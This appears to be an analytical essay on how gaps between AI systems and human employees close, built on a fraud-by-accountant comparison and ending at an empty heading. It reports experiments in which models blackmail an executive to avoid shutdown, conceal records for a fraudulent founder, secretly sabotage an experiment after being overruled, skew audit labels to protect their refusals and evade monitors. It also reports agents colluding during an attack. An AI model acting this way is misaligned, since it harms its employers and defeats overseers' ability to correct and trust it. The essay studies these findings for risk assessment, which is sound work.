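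People who agree about which abilities AI systems lack may disagree about why. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. The online post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* also lists hierarchical planning, along with continual learning, reliability and three other problems. It argues that all six need advances in basic science and that language models have made no progress on any of them. The claim of no progress is hard to defend for reliability, given how much METR's time horizon at 80% success has grown. People still disagree about whether the remaining problems need new science, and the answer affects how much weight a forecaster should put on trends.

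Lists like these also make differences look more temporary than they are. Khoja and Hiscott deliberately left out everything at which models already matched people. A later check of a list of what AI could not do in 2025 will therefore mostly find improvement, but that doesn't show that AI has improved at everything. The list also omits differences that appeared later, such as agents that break a rule because a summary left it out.

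The choice of tests adds to the bias. Once researchers can score an ability automatically, developers can train models to raise that score, so a limit may disappear from the test before it disappears from ordinary work. The people consulted matter too. AISI mostly interviewed experts who think larger language models will be enough for AGI, while 76% of AAAI's respondents thought scaling up current systems was unlikely to produce it. Both groups were asked about obstacles to more capable AI, so neither had much reason to mention that anyone can copy a model's weights, which doesn't hinder developers but is among the differences most likely to last.

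## What follows for a comparison when a difference disappears

In Hesse's table of the Earth and the moon, the missing atmosphere was the reason to doubt that people live on the moon. If astronomers had later found air there, that objection would have failed, and the claim would have gone back to being a guess based on a few similarities. Likewise, when an AI system gains an ability it used to lack, that removes one reason to doubt a prediction of harm but does nothing else to confirm the prediction.

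When a difference disappears, the effect on the comparison depends on what its conclusion needed. The comparison may regain all or part of the support it had lost, or it may mislead in a new way because the system can now do more than a person could. It is also possible that the difference never mattered to the conclusion.

### Support regained in full or in part

A caller with a convincing story can talk a clerk into paying a false invoice. In 2022, one could reasonably object that the same trick wouldn't work on a language model, because a chatbot couldn't pay anybody. The trick requires a target that reads messages from outsiders, can mistake a false one for a true one, and can move money. A model connected to a payment system meets all three conditions. The clerk and the model still differ in many ways, but none of those differences prevents the trick from working, so the comparison applies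 in full again.

Persistent memory answers the objection that an AI system, unlike the accountant who committed fraud for a year, would forget its cover story overnight. But the accountant also got better at fraud over that year, and stored notes alone don't give a system that kind of skill. So the comparison again supports the claim that a system could keep its story straight, but not the claim that it would adapt when the auditor changed methods.

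### A system that can do more than the person

The accountant's knowledge of the auditor stays in her head unless she tells someone, and anyone she tells might report her. But AI assistants at a thousand firms could all read the same store of notes, so one could write something down in the morning and the others could use it that afternoon.

Suppose an assistant has a 1 in 500 chance each month of coming across a type of payment that auditors don't check. Working alone, it would take 500 months on average, or more than 41 years. If a thousand assistants share their notes, the chance that at least one of them finds it in the first month is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, and then they all have it. A firm that judged the risk by how long its own accountant would take would be badly wrong. (The same store would spread a warning about a false supplier just as fast.)

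A developer can prevent this by giving each firm a separate store, but the separation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

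A conspiracy might be a better comparison for this than a single dishonest employee. However, firms often catch human fraudsters through tips, and a ring of 700 people would include many who might talk. We can't infer from the human cases how often one AI agent would report another.

### When the conclusion never needed the property

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems could threaten humanity's future if they make and carry out plans, understand what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve, and outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science or persuasion. Someone who thinks language models are not agents denies that they make and carry out plans.

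An online essay replying to Carlsmith argues that a catastrophe doesn't require an AI that has all three of advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness, because a person can supply the last two. It adapts Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In the new version, the AI is brilliant at its task but plans nothing. A person who wants power breaks the work into steps, chooses when to act and hides the operation. The essay compares this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that had no aims of its own but sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges according to a plan people had made.

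One objection is that the person and the AI together have all three properties, so the essay has only moved the agency from one place to another. Its author replies that the location still matters. Laws and access controls work on people. People who direct AI systems also have to communicate with them, and investigators may be able to detect that communication. One person can also direct only a limited number of systems.

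The argument succeeds if the claim is that AI could help someone cause a catastrophe, since "language models are not agents" was never a reason to doubt that. It fails if the claim is that AI could cause one against everybody's wishes, because the AI would then need to be an agent. The author's point about human attention also suggests that agency affects the scale of the harm even when a person chooses the goal, since someone whose systems can work alone can run many more of them.

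The essay's forecast is weaker. It predicted that highly capable systems would arrive well before systems that plan for themselves, and noted that the language models of its day showed no clear sign of autonomous strategic planning. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. These agents are still far from the strategic ability Carlsmith describes, but the gap between capability and agency is now narrower than the essay assumed.

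The same reasoning applies when a firm's owner is the thief, since he needs only an assistant that does as he asks. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents simulated jobs. In one, the agent works on the laptop of Marcus, an invented founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000. He asks the agent to write to his investors and tidy the records. An AI judge counted how often each model changed or created records in a way that could hide evidence against him. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

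In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, GPT-5.5 showed no sign of recognising the fraud. In other runs it noticed and refused, and in some it warned the victims without telling Marcus. Lynch and colleagues refined the scene by trying it on particular models, so the figures don't rank the models fairly. The figures do show that fraud can happen without the assistant having any dishonest aims, if its user has them.

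### A risk model revised

Reinforcement learning weakened the argument that a language model only simulates characters and has no goals. *Simulators vs Agents* (WillPetillo, 2025) introduces a series of posts whose contributors accept that current systems mix simulation with agency, and ask which of the two controls the other. They revise the picture of AI rather than return to the older one, in which it is an agent that pursues its goal by any means.

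A chess program can play as if it wanted to win whether or not it is simulating a player. A network trained to imitate grandmasters is simulating a player, and it will also imitate their mistakes. AlphaZero, which learned by reinforcement learning, plays to win from every position without simulating a player.

The series applies the same distinction to an AI system that trades shares for a firm. If the agent is in control, it uses its knowledge of people to make money. Penalising it for breaking the law may only teach it to avoid getting caught, because training can punish only lawbreaking that is detected. If the simulator is in control, the system acts as its character would. A character based on ordinary decent people will mostly refuse to trade on inside information, but it may give in if the firm presses it hard enough in its instructions. The contributors make no firm prediction for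 systems in which the two are thoroughly mixed.

The revised model differs from both the reassuring view of 2022 and the older alarming one. WillPetillo points out that an AI might behave safely because it simulates something safe, without being aligned itself, and that it could also simulate dangerous or deceptive characters. A firm that accepts this model has to worry about which characters its instructions and documents might lead the system to simulate, as well as what training has rewarded. One reader objected that people have their own goals, so a simulated person wouldn't automatically want what its user wants. WillPetillo conceded that the post had used "alignment" too loosely.

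The contributors also thought the difference should be measurable, because a simulator would typically produce many characters with independent goals, while an agent would have one coherent goal. This makes the model easier to test than the claim that language models are "really" one or the other.

### Testing the conclusion directly

Franklin needed his list of similarities between lightning and electricity because nobody had yet tested whether a metal point would attract lightning. After French experimenters drew sparks from a thundercloud in 1752, the list was no longer the main evidence. Comparisons between AI systems and employees can lose importance in the same way. While language models took no actions, people could only argue about what a model would do in an employee's position. Now researchers can put a model in that position and observe what it does. The comparison is still useful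 for suggesting what to test.

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues on what they called "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent harms the organisation it works for. Each model had a role in an invented company and access to sensitive information. In one scene, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. In another, it can leak confidential documents. In the most extreme scene, the executive is trapped in a server room that is running out of air, and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services.

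The researchers pressured the models with a threat to replace them and a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The main objection is that the scenes were contrived. Anthropic acknowledged that it had limited the models' choices, and called the scene with the trapped executive extremely contrived. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Lynch as writing that he went through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail, and was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model. So the 96% rate is almost no evidence of how often an assistant in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone. But Lynch had not fitted the prompts to the other models,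 so their success there is evidence that he had not just found a quirk of Claude.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an online reply to the objection, defends the experiments with the simulator view, on which developers train a model to play a helpful assistant. An artificial scene shows what that character does in one set of circumstances, and testing many scenes gradually maps which circumstances lead to which actions. The reply also recommends measuring how hard it is to bring out a harmful action, which would help a firm judge how likely the action is to happen by accident.

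### Why the models misbehaved

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that such behaviour came largely from a gap in Claude's safety training, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it, either directly or through exercises meant to teach other skills. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so it gave the model little guidance about how to act as an agent. The model then treated the scene as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories often do.

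Two results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scene had a name other than Claude. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of which was specifically about blackmail.

This fits the simulator half of the revised risk model. In these experiments, role-playing helps explain why the system behaved like a dishonest employee, whereas in 2022 "it is only playing a part" was a reason to reject that comparison.

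Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on scenes like those in the test. Examples in which the model declined to misbehave reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but examples in which it also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. Conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the text, and also improved behaviour on a broader test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenes resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A good score on a published test can therefore mean that developers have corrected the tested behaviour without correcting the general tendency.

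### Results with the models of 2026

Anyone who repeated the blackmail figures in late 2026 as a description of AI would make the mistake that Bowman found in older papers. An online follow-up to the 2025 experiments tested 22 models, most of them 100 times in each condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in at most 1% of runs, even when the prompt told them that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 99%, and in 64% even when the prompt told it not to endanger anyone. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, never blackmailed but leaked secrets in 49% of runs. In a much smaller replication, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that every model it tested refused both blackmail and espionage under ordinary prompting.

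The low rates are hard to interpret because a model may recognise the test. In its replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scene as a manipulation, and a reader of the 22-model study suggested that this might explain its good behaviour. Lynch and colleagues report that the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. So recognising the test accounts for some of the improvement, at least in that model, though 7% is still far below 96%.

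Their summer 2026 experiments looked for new kinds of misconduct. In one scene, the model works for an AI laboratory and objects to an experiment, and its manager overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed something once, and ten other models never did. Several of those ten also interfered often, but they told the team. Because there were only 20 runs, a model that did nothing wrong in any of them could still have a true misconduct rate of up to about 16%.

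Another experiment is relevant to firms that use one AI system to check another. AI judges read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and labelled the model's response as compliant or not. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview chose the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the prompt said the correct one would help train such refusals out of future models, and 16.7% of the time when the prompt said the wrong one would. A stricter definition reduced the 85.6% error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to answer. Models from other companies made this error much less often, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider important.

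An accountant and her auditor might be friends, but they are different people. If a firm uses the same AI model for both jobs, the auditor may share the accountant's reasons for breaking a rule. This is another way that comparing an AI to an employee can now be misleading.

Real incidents provide the best answer to the charge of contrivance. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes 108 replications based on real incidents, each run with five current models. GPT-5.6 Luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions that recreated an incident (18%) and in one of 549 control sessions. The researchers rated 32 replications as supported and 23 as suggestive, while 51 did not reproduce the harm and two had no control. These results show that agents can cause harm in circumstances nobody invented to make them look bad, but they don't measure how often a model has bad aims, because some of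 the incidents involve attacks on the agents.

### The employee comparison in late 2026

The objections about agency and memory no longer defeat the comparison between an AI system and the dishonest accountant, and the objection about learning is weaker than it was. Several differences remain, and they don't all affect the comparison in the same way.

| Respect | Accountant | AI system at work in the firm | Effect on the prediction of a long fraud |
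|---|---|---|---|
| Source of aims | her own | mostly the instructions, the training or a role the situation suggests | weaker, unless somebody supplies the aim |
| Reliability | kept the fraud going for a year | often fails on the longest tasks | weaker |
| Learning from this firm | improves with practice | keeps notes but gains little skill | weaker |
| Fear of punishment | can lose her job or go to prison | nothing comparable | stronger |
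| Number | one | many copies, which may share notes and tendencies | stronger |
| Testing | the firm can't rehearse her temptations | the firm can run hundreds of trials, though the system may recognise them | weaker, if the firm runs the trials |

The source of the aims is probably the most important of these differences. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for covert misconduct, the rate of scheming rose sharply when the prompt gave an agent the long-term goal of keeping itself deployed, reaching 74% to 81% in the four models tested, which included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An accountant who steals from a firm does so without being given that aim by the firm. The researchers warn that more goal-directed agents may need much weaker cues, so this difference could shrink as well.

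The original conclusion was that an AI system might be able to work against a firm for months, as the accountant did. Direct tests now show models in simulated jobs acting against their employers, so the firm no longer needs an analogy to take that possibility seriously. The tests provide much less evidence that a model could keep this up for months. In the scene where Gemini interfered with an experiment, the prompt described two months of earlier work on the project that the model hadn't actually done. In the replications of real incidents, the median session lasted between 3 and 12 turns, depending on the model. The accountant is still the main evidence about fraud that runs all year, and the first three rows of the table give reasons to think that an AI system would do it less well than she did.

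## How to state a difference with its expiry conditions

The firm's accountant still differs from an AI system in important ways, including how much she learns from the job. A reader in 2028 won't know whether to believe that sentence unless the writer dated it, named the systems tested and explained what would make it false. Douglas Hartree did part of this in 1949, when he limited Lovelace's remark to the machines built or planned "at the time". A writer can do all of it by filling in a short form.

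### The nine entries

| Entry | What to write | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and conclusion | the source, the target and the claim in dispute | Hesse and Bartha on analogy |
| Difference | a property that a test could find present or absent | safety testing |
| Systems and date | which systems somebody checked, how and when | Bowman on reporting failures |
| Link | why the conclusion depends on the property | Hesse and Bartha |
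| Expiry condition | an observation that would show the difference no longer holds | if-then commitments |
| Weakening evidence | results that would shrink the difference without ending it | new proposal |
| Chance of ending | a probability and a date | forecasting |
| Conclusion afterwards | what to believe about the disputed claim once the difference has gone | new proposal |
| Next review | a date or an event | proposals that safety tests should expire |

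Putting the nine together on one form is also a new proposal, and nobody has tested whether people who use it argue any better.

Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI wouldn't soon replace most office workers because models don't learn on the job. Someone else could use the same objection to argue that an AI system couldn't defraud a firm for a year. But an editor's taste takes months to develop, whereas a fraudster might need only a few lessons about which invoices the auditor samples. The objection could therefore be right about jobs and wrong about fraud, so the writer has to name the conclusion it is meant to support.

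No test result can refute "Models don't really learn", because its defender can always reply that the latest improvement wasn't real learning. A testable version could be that AI systems have an average gain below 50% across the six subjects of Continual Learning Bench. Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves through experience. The 50% threshold is arbitrary. The gain that people achieve on the same tasks would be a better threshold, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

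The entry for systems and date should mention the scaffold, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more on this benchmark with its whole history in context than with a notepad. It should give the date of the test, since a paper may appear a year or more after the experiment.

People most often leave out the link between the difference and the conclusion. In this example, the link is that the accountant lasted a year partly because she learned what the auditor ignored, and a system that can't learn this will keep submitting the kind of invoice that gets it caught. A writer can check a link by supposing that the difference vanished and everything else stayed the same. If that wouldn't change the writer's opinion of the conclusion, the difference is irrelevant and can be dropped. The writer should also admit that the link in this example has a gap, since the system might find the auditor's rules in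 a document.

An expiry condition should be an observation that both sides would accept beforehand, such as "A system on sale to the public gains 50% or more across all six subjects, in a test by people who don't sell it." Two people who disagree about AI could both tell whether that had happened, whereas "AI learns like a person" is too vague to check.

Some results will matter even though they don't meet the expiry condition. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores for Claude Opus 5.5 that amount to a gain of about 53% on the benchmark's database questions. That is one subject out of six, and Anthropic sells the model. Someone who had already listed "a large gain on one subject" as weakening evidence would know how to treat this result. Without such a list, readers will be tempted to ignore it or treat it as decisive, depending on what they already believed.

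An estimate of how likely a difference is to end needs a date, since almost any engineering limit is likely to end eventually. The statement also needs to say what we could conclude if the difference ended, so that people don't treat its end as proof of the disputed claim.

When to look again depends on how far the systems are from the expiry condition and how fast they are moving. For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, the time left is

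time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value)

Suppose the best systems can finish tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the difference expires when they can finish tasks that take 320 hours, which is three doublings away. At about 3.6 months per doubling, the recent rate that Faisal relays, the difference would last 11 months, and a review after five months would leave some room for error. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would last 21 months. Where there is no trend to extrapolate, an event, such as the firm changing its model or giving it a new tool, is a better trigger for review than a date.

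### The three objections on the form

All three objections are to the same conclusion, drawn from the same comparison between a dishonest accountant and an AI system working in the firm. The conclusion is that the system could run a fraud for a year, as she did.

| Entry | "It is not an agent" | "It can't learn after deployment" | "It has no persistent memory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | it fails at least half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours | its average gain from experience on Continual Learning Bench is below 50% | it can't use a fact that it met only in an earlier session |
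| Systems and date | GPT-5, August 2025: 50% time horizon of about 3 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history, first half of 2026: 25.4% | ChatGPT until February 2024 |
| Link | a fraud takes many connected steps | the fraudster has to adapt to the auditor | the story in June has to match the story in March |
| Expiry condition | a 50% time horizon of eight hours or more | a gain of 50% or more across all six subjects, measured independently | correct use of such a fact in a new session |
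| Weakening evidence | success on long tasks that consist of many separate short ones | about 53% on the database questions alone (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) | a longer context |
| Chance of ending | already ended: Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, about 12 hours | 50% by the end of 2027 (a guess) | already ended for products with a memory store |
| Conclusion afterwards | a system could carry out the steps, at least in work that resembles software tasks | a system might adapt to the auditor, if something gave it a reason to | a system could keep its story straight, but might not get better at fraud |
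| Next review | when somebody publishes time horizons for accounting work | June 2027, or when a large assistant starts to update its weights for each customer | when the firm changes the product or its settings |

The date in the agent column is less certain than it looks, because METR could not rule out a time horizon as short as five hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Later models can reportedly finish a working week's tasks, which makes it safer to say that the condition has been met. The testable property in this column also doesn't capture everything people might mean by the difference. Someone who means that language models have no lasting aims of their own would reject this entry and would have to propose a different test.

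### Rewriting a vague objection

The forum commenter hmartyb wrote that AI "is not an employee with agency, it is a tool". As it stands, no observation could show that this had stopped being true, since people can call anything a tool. Suppose that hmartyb works for our firm, and that what lies behind the remark is the way the firm has set up its assistant. The objection could then read:

*In December 2026 our assistant can recommend payments but has no means of making them, and a clerk releases each one after comparing it with the order. An assistant that invented a supplier would therefore have to deceive the clerk every time, so a long fraud is less likely than it was with the accountant, who released her own payments. This stops being true on the day the assistant can release any payment without the clerk. It becomes much weaker if the clerk starts to approve payments in batches. There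 is perhaps a 60% chance that one of these will happen by the end of 2027, because the clerk costs money and is slow. If the assistant does get that power, we should treat it like an employee who can both enter and release payments. We will check the settings and the clerk's approval times every quarter.*

The new version applies to one firm and doesn't support any claim about AI in general, which some people will regard as a loss. But it is true, the managers can check it in an afternoon, and it doesn't depend on what "agency" means. It also draws their attention to the clerk, whose approvals matter more to the risk than any theory about language models. The 60% is a guess, which the managers could improve by asking how many similar firms have already dropped the clerk.

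### Weighing a difference for a future system

Someone who is planning for 2027 can't simply assume that a difference will still be there, or that it will have gone. The sensible estimate is an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

P(Q) = *g* · *q*₁ + (1 − *g*) · *q*₀

Q is the disputed conclusion, here that an assistant instructed to pursue a dishonest aim could hide a fraud from the firm's auditor for a year. *g* is the chance that the difference is gone by the date in question, *q*₁ is the chance of Q if it is gone, and *q*₀ is the chance of Q if it is still present. The chance of Q is then *gq*₁ + (1 − *g*)*q*₀, by the ordinary rule for adding the probabilities of two cases that can't both happen.

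Take the learning objection, with *g* = 0.5, *q*₁ = 0.20 and *q*₀ = 0.02. Then P(Q) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. With the other two numbers fixed, other values of *g* give:

| Chance that the difference is gone (*g*) | Chance of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.75 | 15.5% |
| 0.9 | 18.2% |
| 1 | 20% |

People who treat the difference as permanent are using the top row, and people who reply that "future systems will differ" are using the bottom one. Each extra 10 percentage points of *g* adds 1.8 points, because *q*₁ − *q*₀ is 0.18. That gap measures how much the difference matters. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ were equal, the conclusion would be the same whether or not the difference held.

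All three numbers are guesses, though some are easier to improve than others. Forecasters can estimate *g*, but only for a definite property. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, which is a harder test than a 50% gain on a benchmark, so it should have a later date. Experience could set an upper limit on *q*₀. If 150 firms had each used such an assistant for a year and none had suffered such a fraud, the true rate would probably be below about 2% a year. But those firms would know only about the frauds they found, and few of their assistants would have had dishonest instructions. Nobody has direct evidence about *q*₁, because it describes systems that don't exist yet and the fraud examiners' figures cover only people.

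The uncertainty about *q*₁ matters at least as much as the uncertainty about *g*. Varying *g* from 0.25 to 0.75 moves the answer from 6.5% to 15.5%. Keeping *g* at 0.5 and varying *q*₁ from 0.10 to 0.40 moves it from 6% to 21%. People often argue at length about when a limit will end but rarely discuss what would follow.

Sometimes a rough number is enough. Suppose the fraud would cost the firm $200,000 and an additional audit that would certainly catch it costs $5,000. The audit is worth buying if P(Q) is above 2.5%, which only requires *g* to be above about 3%. One person who puts *g* at 0.2 and another who puts it at 0.8 should both buy it. If the audit cost $20,000, P(Q) would have to exceed 10% and *g* would have to exceed about 0.44, so they would have a reason to settle their disagreement.

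The formula treats the difference as either present or gone, but many differences only shrink. A middle case can cover these. For example, there might be a 30% chance that the difference is gone, a 40% chance that it is weaker and a 30% chance that it is unchanged. If the chances of Q in those cases are 20%, 8% and 2%, the overall chance of Q is 9.8%.

Two differences that block the same conclusion need more care. Suppose Q has a 20% chance if the learning gap and the reliability gap both close, and a 2% chance otherwise, and that each gap has an even chance of closing. If they close independently, there is a 25% chance that both do, and P(Q) is 6.5%. If a single advance would close both, that chance is 50% and P(Q) is 11%. Assuming independence would be optimistic, since the same few companies work on both problems, often with the same methods.

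### Safety cases that rest on inability

Engineers in some dangerous industries already have to write a safety case and keep it up to date. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and that engineers maintain them from the start of development until they retire the system.

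*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make for safety into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he doesn't steal (trustworthiness) or because the head of a security service vouches for him (deference). The infant is a good example of inability because infants grow up, and an AI system's inability may also be temporary.

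An inability argument is a disanalogy that somebody intends to rely on. A skilled criminal could cause a certain disaster, but the AI system lacks the skill. To establish this, a red team (people who act as attackers) lists ways the system or its users could cause the disaster. The team then designs safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out the listed plans. Developers train the system on examples of the tasks, in case it has an ability that ordinary questions don't bring out, and check that it still fails.

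The developer also has to show that its systems will remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified" during the deployment window, the period the case covers. Most informal disanalogies lack this step. To extend the window, the developer needs a new assessment, as certificate holders do in other industries. Clymer and his co-authors also want auditors to keep looking for evidence against the case and to revoke the certificate if they find it. They mention in particular that users may discover new ways to get round a model's restrictions, and that a system that learns from its conversations may pick up something dangerous. For example, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, it might work out steps towards a weapon that it didn't know before.

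Developers can make the argument safer by leaving a margin. If a system can't do an easy version of the dangerous task, a small improvement in its scaffold probably won't make it dangerous. But Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as weak for very capable systems. An AI that could do half of all the mental work in a large economy would probably have some of the abilities the argument has to rule out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early cases will rest on inability and later ones will have to argue that nobody will use the dangerous abilities to cause unacceptable harm.

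Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their main example is a person without technical skills who attacks critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player exploits a flaw in a system to find a hidden string of characters. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well real novices and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search.

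At each step the template lists defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence might not support the claim. For example, evaluators may prefer exercises that the model does badly on, because their company wants to release it, or a hostile government may have better training data than the evaluators and get more out of the model. The template also calls for a revision protocol, which sets out how the developer will update the case when circumstances change, such as when criminals find a new method of attack. The protocol isn't much use for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take the model back, so the argument has to hold for every future scaffold and every later round of training.

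*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that such cases often depend on. The first is that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm, and the second is that evaluators will see weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the dangerous version arrives. The second premise makes reviews worthwhile, because even carefully scheduled reviews would miss an ability that appeared suddenly between them.

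### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains a method he helped develop for companies to prepare for abilities that AI doesn't have yet. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay release or development if they aren't ready. His example of X, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to guide someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon.

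The ideal test of that ability would give determined people with no expertise the basic equipment and the model, and see whether they succeeded more often than a group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would involve making weapons. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism, or ask the model questions that would be easy for an expert adviser. A model that fails the easy questions probably lacks the ability, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it has it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards come into force when tests suggest that the model is getting close.

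People who disagree about timing, and so have very different values of *g* in the formula, can still agree on such a promise. Someone who expects the ability next year will expect the promise to lead to safeguards next year, while someone who never expects the ability will expect the promise to require only some testing.

One such condition was met in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a High model only after sufficiently reducing the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

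In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, the company said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

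Before that summer, one could have objected to comparing AI models with expert hackers because the models couldn't break into well-defended systems without a person guiding them. OpenAI had, in effect, written down the expiry condition for this difference more than a year before a model met it. But a commitment only specifies what the developer must do once the condition is met, not what everyone else should believe, so the form has a separate entry for the conclusion afterwards.

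### Validity horizons and resolution criteria

Institutes that test a model before release assume that users will get the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) explains how this assumption can fail if models start to learn from use. Its example is a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. When the assistant refuses a request, users sometimes insist that they have a good reason, and usually they do, so the assistant gradually learns to give in. After six months, the report on its refusals no longer describes how it behaves.

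The post proposes that evaluators state a validity horizon, meaning how long their results should hold, and clear triggers for a new evaluation. One trigger would be drift, where the deployed model has moved more than some measurable distance from the one they tested. None of this exists in mature form. Evaluators would need to know how quickly behaviour changes as the weights change, and O'Neill and colleagues found damage after twenty small updates, which suggests that it can change quickly.

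The post itself contains dated claims, including that large assistants learned nothing from their conversations and that continual learning for the most advanced models was still some way off. Cursor's frequent updates to Composer are a partial exception. Cursor tests each version before release, so its evaluations still describe the model that users get, but each evaluation may hold for only a few hours.

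Each question on a forecasting site such as Metaculus comes with resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the answer. They normally give a deadline, the source that will settle the matter and what happens in awkward cases. The online argument about whether "LLMs do not optimize for a goal" would still be a valid objection in 2030 had a date but no such rules. One could ask instead, "By 31 December 2030, will an independent evaluator report that a language-model system steered towards the same unrequested result in at least half of 20 differently worded assignments?" If the two people rejected this test, they would at least be arguing about what optimising for a goal involves.

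Clear criteria also make it possible to score forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who gave 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. After scoring forecasters on a few dozen questions about which limits of AI would end and when, we would have some idea whose values of *g* to use.

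### When the threshold is on a poor proxy

In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company favours basing these limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and equals *e* raised to the model's average training penalty. If the probability a model gives each correct next token rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its perplexity falls from 5 to 1.25.

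Perplexity is easy to compute and precise, but it can miss the abilities that matter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. They would probably also miss gains from agentic training, which can make a system better at its task while moving its probabilities away from what people would write. A limit based only on perplexity could then show no change, or even a decline, when the system had improved.

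The remedy is to demand evidence for the assumption that the proxy follows the property. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and defend assumptions like this one, and halt development if they can't. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) offers a checklist for judging whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Someone filling in the form can more simply name two proxies with different weaknesses and let either one trigger a review. For the learning objection, the two proxies could be a benchmark gain and a count of how often an assistant at a real firm repeats a mistake after being corrected.

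### When the test stops measuring

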